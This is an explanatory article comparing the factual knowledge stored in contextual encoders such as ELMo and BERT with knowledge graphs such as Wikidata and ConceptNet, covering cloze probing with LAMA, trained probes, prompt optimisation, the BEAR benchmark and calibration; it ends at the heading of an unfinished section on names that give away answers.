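# What contextual word embeddings such as ELMo and BERT know about the world, compared with knowledge graphs

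## What are contextual word embeddings and knowledge graphs?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. Programs compare words by comparing their vectors, so embeddings are more useful the closer together they place words with related meanings. Until 2018, most language software used one fixed vector per word. That year, two neural networks, ELMo and BERT, popularised vectors that depend on the sentence around the word. These vectors are called contextual word embeddings, and a network that produces them is called a contextual encoder.

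A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as labelled links between things, such as a "born in" link from Dante to Florence. A user retrieves a fact by following its link.

The two technologies are built very differently. Researchers began to compare them in earnest after *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) tested whether ELMo and BERT could complete sentences such as "Dante was born in ____". Both encoders were trained on plain text, not on a list of facts, yet BERT in particular filled the gap correctly often enough that a comparison with a database seemed fair.

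### From fixed vectors to contextual ones

GloVe is a standard example of the older, static kind of embedding. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from a table of counts, $X_{ik}$, the number of times word $k$ occurs near word $i$ in a large body of text. Their illustration uses ice and steam. In a body of 6 billion words, "solid" has a share of the words near "ice" that is 8.9 times its share of the words near "steam". For "gas" the ratio is 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, it is close to one. Ratios like these carry some of a word's meaning, and GloVe packs them into vectors by adjusting the numbers until, for each pair of words that occur together,

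$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_k + b_i + \tilde{b}_k \approx \log X_{ik}$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$, $\tilde{w}_k$ is a second vector for word $k$, used when it is a neighbour, and the two $b$ terms are constants that adjust for how common each word is.

The resulting vectors contain some facts about the world. Adding and subtracting them solves many analogies of the form "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?" The best version of GloVe got about 82 percent of such meaning-based questions right, and most of the questions were about people or places. Static embeddings therefore captured some geography years before ELMo, and any claim about what context adds has to take this into account.

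A static embedding cannot separate two senses of one spelling. The word "play" has a single GloVe vector, and its nearest neighbours are words related to games and sport, such as "game", "players", "football" and "multiplayer", rather than theatre.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) built ELMo to deal with this, and described it in *Deep contextualized word representations*. ELMo contains two language models, which are networks that estimate the probability of a word given other words. The forward model predicts each word in a sentence from the words before it, and the backward model predicts each word from the words after it. Both are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process one word at a time and carry a running summary along. Training raises the probability that the two models assign to real text.

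Once training is over, nobody needs the predictions themselves. The useful product is the set of internal vectors that the networks compute on the way. At each position $k$ in a sentence ELMo has three: a context-free vector $\mathbf{h}_{k,0}$, which it computes from the word's spelling, and one from each of two LSTM layers, $\mathbf{h}_{k,1}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{k,2}$, in which the forward and backward halves sit side by side. A weighted sum turns the three into one vector per word:

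$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j \, \mathbf{h}_{k,j}$$

The weights $s_j$ add up to one. They and the overall scale $\gamma$ are learned from the training data for each task ELMo is applied to.

These networks give the two senses of "play" different vectors. Peters and colleagues took the baseball sentence "Chico Ruiz made a spectacular play on Alusik's grounder" and searched a collection of other sentences for the occurrence of "play" with the nearest vector. It was in a sentence about an athlete's excellent all-round play. For a sentence in which Olivia de Havilland signs up for a Broadway play, the nearest occurrence was in a sentence about actors with parts in a successful play. On a formal test of picking the right dictionary sense, the vectors from ELMo's upper layer scored 69.0, a modest improvement over the 65.9 scored by a rule that always picks the first sense in the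 dictionary.

BERT came from Google eight months later. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, objected that ELMo only glues together two one-way readings, neither of which has access to the other side of the sentence. BERT is a Transformer, a network in which every layer recomputes each word's vector as a mixture of the vectors of all the words in the passage, so that left and right context combine from the first layer on. This creates a difficulty for training. If information flows freely in both directions through many layers, the word to be predicted leaks into its own prediction. Devlin and colleagues therefore hide it. They pick 15 percent of the positions in a passage at random and train the network to recover the original words there, which makes BERT a masked language model. (A generative model such as OpenAI's GPT keeps to the left-hand context and predicts the next word.)

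In the BERT paper's example, the target word is "hairy" in the sentence "my dog is hairy". Training replaces the target with a special mask symbol 80% of the time and with a random word 10% of the time, giving "my dog is apple", and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. Because nothing marks which ordinary words are genuine, the network has to maintain a usable vector for every position. A second task trains BERT to predict whether one passage followed another in the source document.

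The example also suggests how facts could get into such a network. Grammar limits what can follow "my dog is" to an adjective or a noun phrase. To predict "hairy" rather than "metallic", the network has to learn regularities about dogs, or at least about how people write about them. The same applies to predicting a hidden birthplace in a biography. Devlin and colleagues excluded Wikipedia's lists, tables and headers from the training text, so BERT learned whatever it holds about birthplaces from sentences.

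Petroni and colleagues list the sizes of the encoders and the text behind them. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets.

| Encoder | Parameters | Training text | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo (original) | 93.6 million | Google Billion Word | 800 million |
| ELMo 5.5B | 93.6 million | English Wikipedia and news | 5.5 billion |
| BERT-base | 110 million | English Wikipedia and BookCorpus | 3.3 billion |
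| BERT-large | 340 million | English Wikipedia and BookCorpus | 3.3 billion |

The encoders became famous for their scores on language tasks. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, adding ELMo's vectors to an existing system raised its score from 81.1 to 85.8, and BERT, after further training on the task itself, reached 93.2. These scores are weak evidence that the encoders store facts, because each SQuAD question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer, and a system can do well by finding it there. Researchers needed other tests to find out what an encoder retains from its original training, and most of those tests took their material from knowledge graphs.

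### Triples, schemas and two kinds of graph

A knowledge graph is made up of triples of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) gives the standard definition of a knowledge graph as a set of entities $E$, a set of relation types $R$, and a set of triples $(s, r, o)$, where $s$ and $o$ are in $E$ and $r$ is in $R$. The paper uses "knowledge base" and "knowledge graph" interchangeably, as does much of the literature.

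Most large graphs also have a schema, which lists the allowed types of entity and relation and how they may combine. For instance, a schema might specify that "born-in" links a person to a place. This makes answers precise and easy to check, but it also makes the graph somewhat less flexible and requires human labour. Some graphs enforce their schema more strictly than others. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a tutorial survey, points out that maintainers can let a graph's data grow before they define a schema, which is harder in a conventional database of tables.

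Wikidata is the best-known encyclopedic graph. Volunteers edit it, as they do its sister project Wikipedia. Its entities are things, each with its own identifier, so the poet Dante and any other Dante are separate entries. By early 2025 it held 1.65 billion statements. That total can be misleading because, according to The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, about a third of Wikidata's items were records of scholarly articles, which are now in a separate graph.

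ConceptNet is a commonsense graph. Wikidata has entries for particular people and places, while ConceptNet covers things that everybody knows and few people write down, such as that a dog has a tail (dog, HasA, tail) or that a car is for driving. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, count over 21 million links between about 8 million nodes, with a core set of 36 relations. ConceptNet is partly crowdsourced. About 18 million of the links come from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, and supply most of ConceptNet's vocabulary in many languages. The commonsense statements come largely from Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected them from the public, and from online games designed to elicit them.

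ConceptNet's nodes are words and phrases, usually with no distinction of sense. For example, "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share one node. Speer and colleagues chose this design because ambiguous words are easy to match to ordinary text, and they note that systems that learn word vectors from text represent words the same way. In this respect, ConceptNet is more like GloVe than like Wikidata, and BERT can distinguish senses that a hand-built graph combines in one node.

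### Finding Dante's birthplace

A user who wants to know where Dante was born can query a knowledge graph with (Dante, born-in, X). The software finds the node for Dante, follows the link labelled "born-in" and returns whatever is at the other end. It returns nothing if no such link exists or if the user asks for a relation under a name that the schema lacks.

An encoder needs the query in the form of a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ____". Researchers call this a cloze query, after a type of reading test from the 1950s. In BERT's case the mask symbol fills the gap. The network processes the sentence through all its layers and ends with a vector $\mathbf{h}$ at the masked position, 1,024 numbers long in BERT-large. An output layer then gives every word $w$ in the vocabulary $V$ a score, by multiplying $\mathbf{h}$ with a row of learned weights for that word and adding a constant:

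$$s_w = \mathbf{W}_w \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_w$$

A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(s_w)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(s_v)}$$

The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so sorting the vocabulary by $p(w)$ ranks the answers the same way as sorting by score. The encoder's prediction counts as correct if "Florence" ranks first.

Petroni and colleagues show such a list from BERT-large for another Florentine, the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. They report the natural logarithms of the probabilities, and the last column gives the probabilities themselves.

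| Rank | Word for "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ____" | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome | −1.8 | about 17% |
| 2 | Florence | −1.8 | about 17% |
| 3 | Naples | −1.9 | about 15% |
| 4 | Milan | −2.4 | about 9% |
| 5 | Bologna | −2.5 | about 8% |

The gap between Florence and the first-ranked word is smaller than the rounding in the scores. The Conti query still counts as a failure under the usual measure, precision at one (P@1), which is the share of queries for which the correct answer ranks first. It counts as a success under precision at ten, which accepts a correct answer anywhere in the top ten. The softmax gives every word some probability, so an encoder always produces a ranking, even if the fact never occurred in its training text. Its output therefore has no equivalent of a missing link in a knowledge graph.

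Petroni and colleagues used a slightly different procedure for ELMo, averaging the forward model's probabilities from just before the gap with the backward model's from just after it. When the gap comes at the end of a sentence, only a full stop follows it, so the backward model has almost no context. Such queries probably understate the knowledge stored in ELMo.

### What the two main tests can establish

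Petroni and colleagues built a collection of fill-in-the-blank queries called LAMA from thousands of triples in Wikidata, ConceptNet and other sources, using one hand-written sentence pattern for most relations. They allowed only single-word answers, and they had every model rank the same list of about 21,000 words, because the right word is less likely to rank first in a longer list. BERT-large ranked the right word first for about a third of the Wikidata facts.

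An encoder passes a cloze query when it ranks the right word above the others for that wording, but a pass doesn't show why it did so. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may simply have learned which objects tend to occur with which subjects. All five predictions for Conti are Italian cities, and an Italian-sounding name might be enough to produce them without any information about the man himself. A surface cue is a feature of the wording that allows a correct guess in this way.

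A failure is no more conclusive, because another phrasing might have worked. Petroni and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains. Sometimes the sentence leaves out information that the relation in the graph specifies. For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ____", BERT-large ranked Manila first and February third, while Wikidata's answer is the Philippines. The relation specifies a country of origin, but a city or a month also fits the sentence.

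The second main test is the trained probe. Researchers leave the encoder unchanged, collect the vectors it produces for a set of words or sentences, and train a small classifier to predict some property from those vectors. The reasoning, as Belinkov (2021) describes it in *Probing Classifiers*, is that if the classifier does well on examples it was not trained on, the vectors must contain information about the property. Most early probes tested for grammatical properties, such as parts of speech. The method works just as well for facts about the world, and *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applies it to geography by training a probe to predict which countries share a border.

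Trained probes avoid the trouble with wording and bring a trouble of their own, which is that the probe learns too. Given enough capacity, it can memorise the examples in its training data and score well on vectors that contain little of interest. Belinkov notes that probes extract a good deal even from networks with random weights. Hewitt and Liang proposed a remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They train the same kind of probe a second time on labels assigned at random, where memorising is the only way to succeed, and subtract:

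$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A probe that scored 85 percent on real borders and 80 percent on shuffled ones would have a selectivity of five points, so its 85 percent would be very weak evidence that the embeddings encode borders. The Rome study shuffles its labels ten times and uses the average score as its baseline. Simple linear probes are generally more selective than complex ones. The problem persists with newer models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, also warns that high accuracy may reflect the power of the classifier.

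Even a selective probe shows only that a classifier can extract the information from an encoder, which may not use that information in its own predictions. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a certain property was useless for the task, and probes could still recover the property. Cloze queries are better in this respect because the answer comes from the encoder's own output layer, with no further training. An encoder can therefore succeed with a trained probe and fail on a cloze query, or the reverse.

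### Two senses of "know"

Petroni and colleagues say a model knows a fact if it correctly predicts the hidden object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) observe that this protocol requires only one successful wording, and they ask whether that is enough. A model might give Berlin for "The capital of Germany is ____" but Hamburg for "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ____". It knows the capital in the lenient sense of having given the right answer once, but not in a strict sense that requires the right answer however the question is phrased.

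Philosophers have even stricter standards. Some of the definitions that Fierro and colleagues review require a justification, or require that a model that predicts Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami also be right about what follows from that. But most experiments on encoders test one of the two simpler senses, and it helps to check which one before accepting a claim about "knowledge".

A knowledge graph stores Dante's birthplace under one relation name, and a query that doesn't use that name fails. The user, or other software, has to recognise that "where was he born?" and "what was his birthplace?" are the same question. An encoder such as BERT accepts either phrasing, which is much of its appeal, but this also means it can give contradictory answers to the two.

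In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured two senses in which a model can know a fact. They wrote several paraphrases for each of 38 relations, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ____" and "Seinfeld premiered on ____", and counted the facts a model gets right under at least one wording and the facts it gets right under all of them. The second count requires answers to be correct as well as consistent, because a rule that always gives the most common answer for a relation is perfectly consistent but mostly wrong. For BERT-large, the first count is more than twice the second.

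## How many facts about named things can these encoders recall?

Nobody can list everything an encoder has retained, so researchers estimate how much it knows by testing it on samples of facts. Petroni and colleagues made the first large estimate with LAMA, a test in which BERT-large got about a third of the Wikidata facts right. Some researchers later found that better-worded queries recover more facts, which suggests that the estimate was too low. Others found that a program can score surprisingly well without knowing any of the facts, so the estimate may also have been too high.

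### The LAMA queries

LAMA has four parts.

| Part | Queries | Relations | Origin of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 3 | One hand-written pattern per relation |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 41 | One hand-written pattern per relation |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 16 | A volunteer's sentence that contains both words |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | A question rewritten by hand as a statement |

Google-RE contains birthplaces, birth dates and places of death extracted by hand from Wikipedia. T-REx is a sample of Wikidata, with at most 1,000 triples per relation. Most later studies use only T-REx. For SQuAD, the researchers turned questions such as "Who developed the theory of relativity?" into "The theory of relativity was developed by ____".

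The single-word rule exists because one mask symbol stands for exactly one entry in an encoder's vocabulary, which contains both whole words and fragments of words. The vocabularies also differ in size (ELMo's has about 800,000 entries and BERT's about 30,000), so every model had to rank the same 21,000 words. The rule excludes any name that an encoder splits into fragments. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) checked the names of 194 member countries of the United Nations and found that one standard version of BERT splits 32 percent of them. RoBERTa, a 2019 retraining of BERT's design on more text, splits 88 percent. The remaining names are mostly common ones, which encoders probably know more about.

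### What the encoders scored

Petroni and colleagues compared the encoders with three kinds of baseline. The simplest always gives the most common answer for the relation, whatever the subject.

Another is a relation extractor, a 2017 program that reads sentences and outputs triples. The researchers gave it the Wikipedia sentences that express the test facts, then queried the small knowledge graph it built from them. Such programs often fail to match a name in the text to the right entity, so the researchers ran it once with plain string matching and once with an "oracle" that supplied the correct match. With the oracle, the program got credit if it found any triple of the right type in the sentence, even when the subject or object was wrong.

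For SQuAD, the baseline is DrQA, a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia and reads what it finds.

| Precision at one (%) | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo (original) | 2.0 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo 5.5B | 3.0 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| BERT-base | 9.8 | 31.1 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| BERT-large | 10.5 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| Most common answer | 4.4 | 22.0 | 4.8 | – |
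| Relation extractor, string matching | 1.2 | 6.1 | – | – |
| Relation extractor, oracle | 7.6 | 33.8 | – | – |
| DrQA | – | – | – | 37.5 |

BERT-large's T-REx score impressed people because it was within two points of the extractor's, even though the extractor had the relevant sentence and an oracle to help. BERT had only its weights and had not been trained for the task. At the time, building a graph from text meant chaining together several programs like the extractor, many of which needed labelled examples and a fixed schema. The researchers suspected that BERT had an advantage because it had processed more text, but giving the extractor another 103 million words made no significant difference. On SQuAD, BERT-large was 20 points behind DrQA, but the gap narrowed to about six (57.1 against 63.5) when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten counted.

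This comparison uses a graph that a program extracted from text. Wikidata itself would score close to 100 percent on T-REx, because the queries come from Wikidata. When Wiland and colleagues checked 100 random T-REx facts against other sources, they confirmed 97.

ELMo's 4.7 percent is a poor measure of what it retained. Its scores are far below what guessing the most common answer gets, and a shortage of training text can't explain them. Transformer-XL, a left-to-right model in the same study, scored 18.3 on T-REx after training on about an eighth as many words as the original ELMo. Part of the cause is the position of the gap, which puts ELMo's backward half at a disadvantage. The researchers also tested real Wikipedia sentences with the object hidden, ten per fact, and the right answer's average rank under ELMo was not far from its rank under BERT.

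BERT's scores vary widely between relations, which its average doesn't show. BERT-large scored 74.5 on one-to-one relations, 34.2 on many-to-one relations such as place of birth, and 24.3 on many-to-many relations such as sharing a border. The one-to-one score covers only two relations, "capital" and its inverse "capital of", so it measures recall of capitals. Always giving the most common answer would score only 1.8 on those two relations, but 22.0 on many-to-many relations, 2.3 points below BERT-large.

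### How much of the score is guessing?

Always giving the most common answer works well on T-REx because some answers appear far more often than others. In its "continent" relation, 72 percent of the answers are Antarctica. Wiland and colleagues attribute this to random sampling from Wikidata, which picks up many small islands that few texts outside an encyclopedia mention.

One might conclude that two thirds of BERT-large's 32.3 is luck of this kind. That goes too far, because the baseline has access to the distribution of answers in the test and BERT does not. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, separated the two with a stricter average. For each relation $r$ with a set of distinct answers $Y_r$, they compute accuracy for each answer separately and then take the mean:

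$$\text{accuracy}_r = \frac{1}{|Y_r|} \sum_{y \in Y_r} \frac{\text{correct predictions among facts with answer } y}{\text{number of facts with answer } y}$$

When accuracy is averaged over the possible answers, with each answer counting equally, a program that always outputs "Antarctica" for a relation with seven possible answers scores one seventh, however many of the places are in Antarctica. Under this measure, the score for always giving the most common answer falls from 22.0 to 2.2. BERT-base falls only from 31.1 to 22.8, and BERT-large from 32.3 to 25.7.

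So most of BERT's correct predictions depend on the subject of the query. But they could depend only on the subject's name. Researchers have tested this possibility with stricter versions of LAMA, which the next section covers.

### Searching for better wording

If LAMA's scores are only a lower bound on what BERT retains, better query sentences should raise them. Some of the hand-written patterns were poorly worded. *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) gives the example "[name] is affiliated with the ____ religion", where the blank needs an adjective such as "Islamic" but the answer in the data is the noun "Islam".

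Jiang and colleagues looked for better patterns, called prompts, in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words that connect them. They also machine-translated existing prompts into German and back to get paraphrases. They chose among up to 40 candidates of each kind by measuring accuracy on a set of Wikidata triples that does not overlap with LAMA.

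The single best prompt per relation raised BERT-base from 31.1 to 34.1 and BERT-large from 32.3 to 39.4. "[name] who converted to ____" beat the original religion prompt by 60 points. Tiny edits mattered too: changing "plays in ____ position" to "plays at ____ position" added 23 points for that relation. Different prompts also succeed on different facts, so the researchers combined them. Each candidate answer $y$ for subject $x$ and relation $r$ gets a weighted sum of its log probabilities under the prompts $t_i$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to one and come from the training triples:

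$$s(y) = \sum_i w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i)$$

This brought BERT-base to 39.6 and BERT-large to 43.9. BERT-large reaches 56.1 if a fact counts as known when any one of the prompts retrieves it, but with dozens of attempts at each fact, some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used prompts that did not have to be English. The method places five or seven "trigger" words, all initially mask symbols, between the subject and the blank. It estimates which vocabulary words would help most in a given position by using the gradient, which measures how the probability of the right answers responds to small changes in the input. It then tests the top candidates, keeps the best one and repeats. For the relation between musicians and the genre they play, the resulting prompt for Hall Overton is "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ____".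 BERT-base scored 43.3 with such prompts, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier work had estimated.

### Prompts that learn the answers

A search over training facts can find a prompt whose wording retrieves stored knowledge, but the wording may also add new information about the answers. To limit this, Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and correct answers from their prompts, though they acknowledge that with lopsided data the prompts often just make the most common answer more likely.

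Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how serious the problem is. They first built an even more powerful search, OptiPrompt. A prompt does not have to consist of words at all, because the network turns each word into a vector before doing anything else with it. OptiPrompt adjusts those vectors directly, leaves the rest of the network alone and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(o_i \mid s_i, \mathbf{v})$$

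where $s_i$ and $o_i$ are the subject and object of the $i$-th of $n$ training facts for a relation, and $\mathbf{v}$ stands for the adjustable vectors. BERT-base now scored 48.6.

Then they ran the same search on a network with BERT's architecture and random weights. This network has never processed any text, so its correct answers must all come from the prompt's training data. On a subset of LAMA that suits several encoders, it got 19.9 percent right, against 50.8 percent for the real BERT-base. For continents it got 72.3 percent by answering "Antarctica" every time, while the real BERT-base with the hand-written continent prompt got 25.4 percent.

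The training facts also contain subtler patterns. A word-counting classifier with no language model predicted 24.6 percent of the LAMA answers. It learned, for example, that a subject with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and that a Chevrolet Impala is made by Chevrolet.

AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, but its prompts can still favor common answers. On the real BERT, its prompts for six relations produce the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time. One of them, "[name] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ____", yields "bishop" for every person in the test. Even Jiang's readable prompts show some of this effect. Inserting "a" into "has the position of ____" raises the share of "bishop" predictions from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, while the true share is 27.3 percent.

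BERT may hold many of the facts that a random network can also get right, so subtracting the random network's 19.9 from 50.8, which leaves about what the hand-written prompts score, could undercount the facts BERT holds. Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact is easy if the word-counting classifier or a BERT with randomised weights can predict it after training on the same examples, and hard otherwise.

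| BERT-base accuracy (%) | Hand-written | Mined or paraphrased | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard facts (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All facts | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt's 11-point gain over the hand-written prompts shrinks to 2.4 points on the hard facts, so most of that gain did not come from BERT. OptiPrompt still gains almost nine points on those facts. Some hard facts may follow patterns that none of the three control models picked up, so even 33.0 is not a strict lower bound. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still treats the source of such gains as unresolved.

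Some evidence for hidden knowledge doesn't depend on an optimised prompt. When Adolphs and colleagues put ten completed examples of a relation before the query, BERT-large's T-REx score rose to 44.8 without any training. With no example, its first guess for "Rodmarton is a ____" is "farmer". After "M.S.I. Airport is a airport", which shows only what kind of answer is wanted, its top two guesses are "town" and "village". Rodmarton is an English village. However, their best results use examples with similar subjects, which can give the answer away, as "Nantmor is a village" does here. On Google-RE, examples made BERT-large worse. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), which tests each fact with many prompts, also finds that models hold more facts than the best single prompt reveals.

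### Recall compared with reading

Another way to detect stored facts is to show BERT a sentence that contradicts them. Shin and colleagues gave BERT a sentence stating a fact, followed by a query about it. With the hand-written LAMA prompts, BERT answered 69 percent of the queries correctly. They then changed the facts in the sentences, for instance by moving the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and counted the new answer as correct. BERT's accuracy dropped to 28 percent, while a conventional relation extractor stayed at about 58 percent. BERT had evidently been relying on stored facts as well as on the sentence. The inserted answers were random, though, so some of the drop may only reflect BERT's tendency not to predict implausible words.

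BERT answers many more factual queries correctly when it can read accurate text than when it relies on recall. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) added one automatically retrieved Wikipedia paragraph to each T-REx query, which raised BERT-large's accuracy from 32.3 to 43.1 percent. With a passage already known to be relevant, accuracy reached 62.6 percent, and accuracy on dates of birth rose from 1.4 to 98.1 percent.

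### BEAR, a more balanced test

Wiland and colleagues designed BEAR to remove LAMA's main defects. It contains 7,731 queries from 60 Wikidata relations. Each relation has a closed list of answers, and each answer is correct equally often, so a model can't raise its score by favouring a common one. The researchers removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as the Apple Watch, and preferred subjects with many Wikipedia readers to obscure ones, such as little-known islands. Each relation has three wordings, and a model's score is its average over them.

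The scoring also differs from LAMA's. BEAR fills the gap with each possible answer in turn and asks which complete sentence the model finds most probable. This allows answers of any length and works for generative models, which cannot fill a gap in the middle of a sentence. For a generative model, the log probability of a sentence $x$ is the sum over its tokens, the words and fragments $x_t$, each given the ones before it:

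$$\log P(x) = \sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A masked model has no such quantity, because its training never involves the probability of a whole sentence. BEAR uses a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. It hides one token at a time, records the log probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and adds up the results:

$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

Here $x_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence without token $t$. BERT splits some words into pieces, such as "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". Each piece is easy to predict from the other two, so long words would get inflated scores. When scoring a piece, BEAR therefore also hides the later pieces of the same word. To answer a query about Uganda's capital, the program scores "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu" and so on, and picks the sentence with the highest score.

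RoBERTa-large scored 21.5 percent, BERT-large 19.9 and BERT-base 18.4, compared with 4.7 for random choice. All three models' scores are well below the LAMA results, even though the model now chooses among about 23 answers for most relations instead of 21,000 words.

Chance may also be too low a baseline for BEAR scores. Wiland and colleagues tested BioGPT, a generative model trained only on the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers, which contain little of the general knowledge in BEAR. It scored 10.8, compared with 19.0 for GPT-2 medium, a model of similar design trained on web pages. Some of the 10.8 may be real knowledge, because biomedical abstracts mention countries and universities. But part of any BEAR score probably comes from matching names to plausible answers.

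Results on BEAR also depend on how the prompt is worded. BERT-base identified 63 percent of countries from their capitals when the prompt was "[city] is the capital of [country]", but 20 percent when it was "[country] has its governmental seat in [city]". Far too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain this drop. Meta's generative Llama 2 models showed no such drop.

### Does size or the training task matter more?

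*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) extended BEAR to five wordings per relation and ran it on 29 models, including ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT. The table covers some of these models. OPT and Llama are Meta's families of generative models, and Qwen is Alibaba's.

| Model | Kind | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
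| RoBERTa-base | Masked | 125 million | 16.0 | 48 |
| OPT-125M | Generative | 125 million | 15.6 | 30 |
| BERT-large | Masked | 335 million | 19.3 | 45 |
| OPT-350M | Generative | 350 million | 19.0 | 27 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 355 million | 21.1 | 44 |
| ModernBERT-large | Masked | 335 million | 22.0 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Generative | 800 million | 21.6 | 25 |
| OPT-6.7B | Generative | 6.7 billion | 42.8 | 15 |
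| Llama-3.1-8B | Generative | 8 billion | 62.2 | 9 |

The first four rows contain two pairs of models of nearly equal size, and within each pair the accuracies differ by less than half a point. Other comparisons favour the masked models a little. RoBERTa-large scores 21.1 and GPT-2 medium 18.4 with the same number of parameters, and ModernBERT-large slightly outscores a recent Qwen model more than twice its size. Wiland and colleagues also found a slight advantage for masked models and suggest that learning from the text on both sides of a gap captures facts more effectively.

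Size makes a much bigger difference. Within the OPT family, accuracy rises from 19.0 at 350 million parameters to 42.8 at 6.7 billion. Size isn't the only factor, though, since Google's Gemma-2B reaches 50.0 with less than a third as many parameters as OPT-6.7B. The newer families were trained on different text and with different methods, and these comparisons cannot separate the effects of the two. The Llama and Qwen models in the table were also instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* finds that this reduces factual recall, so their scores may understate what the original training stored.

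The encoders' low scores come mostly from small models. No English-language encoder in the comparison has more than 355 million parameters, so we can't tell from these data how an encoder the size of Llama would do.

### Confidence

An encoder always ranks some answer first, so a user must rely on its probabilities alone to decide when to ignore that answer. In the LAMA experiments, Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large was right more often when it gave its first choice a higher probability, although probabilities that follow this pattern can still be much too high.

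Kissling and colleagues measured how much too high the models' confidence is. They applied the softmax to the scores of all the candidate sentences and took the highest resulting probability as the model's confidence. They then sorted the predictions by confidence into 20 groups of equal size and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The calibration error is the average gap between the two. A model that is 80 percent confident and right 80 percent of the time has an error of zero.

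BERT-large's error is 45 points, mostly from overconfidence. OPT-350M, which is about as large and as accurate, has an error of 27. All the masked models in the study have errors of at least 40 points. Kissling and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the pseudo-log-likelihood, which is good enough to rank sentences but does not correspond to a probability. A plausible explanation is that the sum counts the same association twice, once when scoring the capital given the country and again when scoring the country given the capital, which widens the gaps between candidates. If so, some of the overconfidence comes from the scoring method rather than the encoder.

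Kissling and colleagues get more realistic confidence estimates by averaging confidence over all five wordings, counting zero for each wording that produces a different answer. This reduces the error in BERT-large's confidence from 45 points to 20, ModernBERT-large's from 40 to 12, and OPT-350M's to 10.

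## Do they remember the facts or guess from cues in the question?

An encoder might complete "The native language of Jean Marais is ____" correctly because it retained something about Jean Marais, a French actor, or only because Jean is a common French name. LAMA counts both as knowledge. From 2019 on, several groups tried to separate recall from guessing by removing one cue at a time, such as a revealing name or a prompt that favours a common answer. Others tested whether models responded correctly to an added "not", which should change the answer, or a misleading word, which shouldn't.

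### How a guesser can pass

Imagine a program that has no record of any individual. It guesses a person's birthplace only from the language their name sounds like, and answers with a big city where people speak that language. In a test of 100 people, 40 have French-sounding names, 30 Italian and 30 Japanese, so the program answers Paris, Rome or Tokyo. If 20 of the first group were born in Paris, 10 of the second in Rome and 12 of the third in Tokyo, it scores 42 percent.

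In general, let $P(g)$ be the share of people in name group $g$, and $P(c \mid g)$ the share of that group born in city $c$. The best score a name-guesser can reach is

$$\text{P@1} = \sum_g P(g) \, \max_c P(c \mid g)$$

The score depends heavily on the test. If the 100 people come from 25 cities, four from each, the program can be right at most 12 times, because it still gives only three different answers. If the test leaves out everyone whose name points to the right city, the program scores zero. Researchers have changed LAMA in both ways.

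### Names that give away the answer

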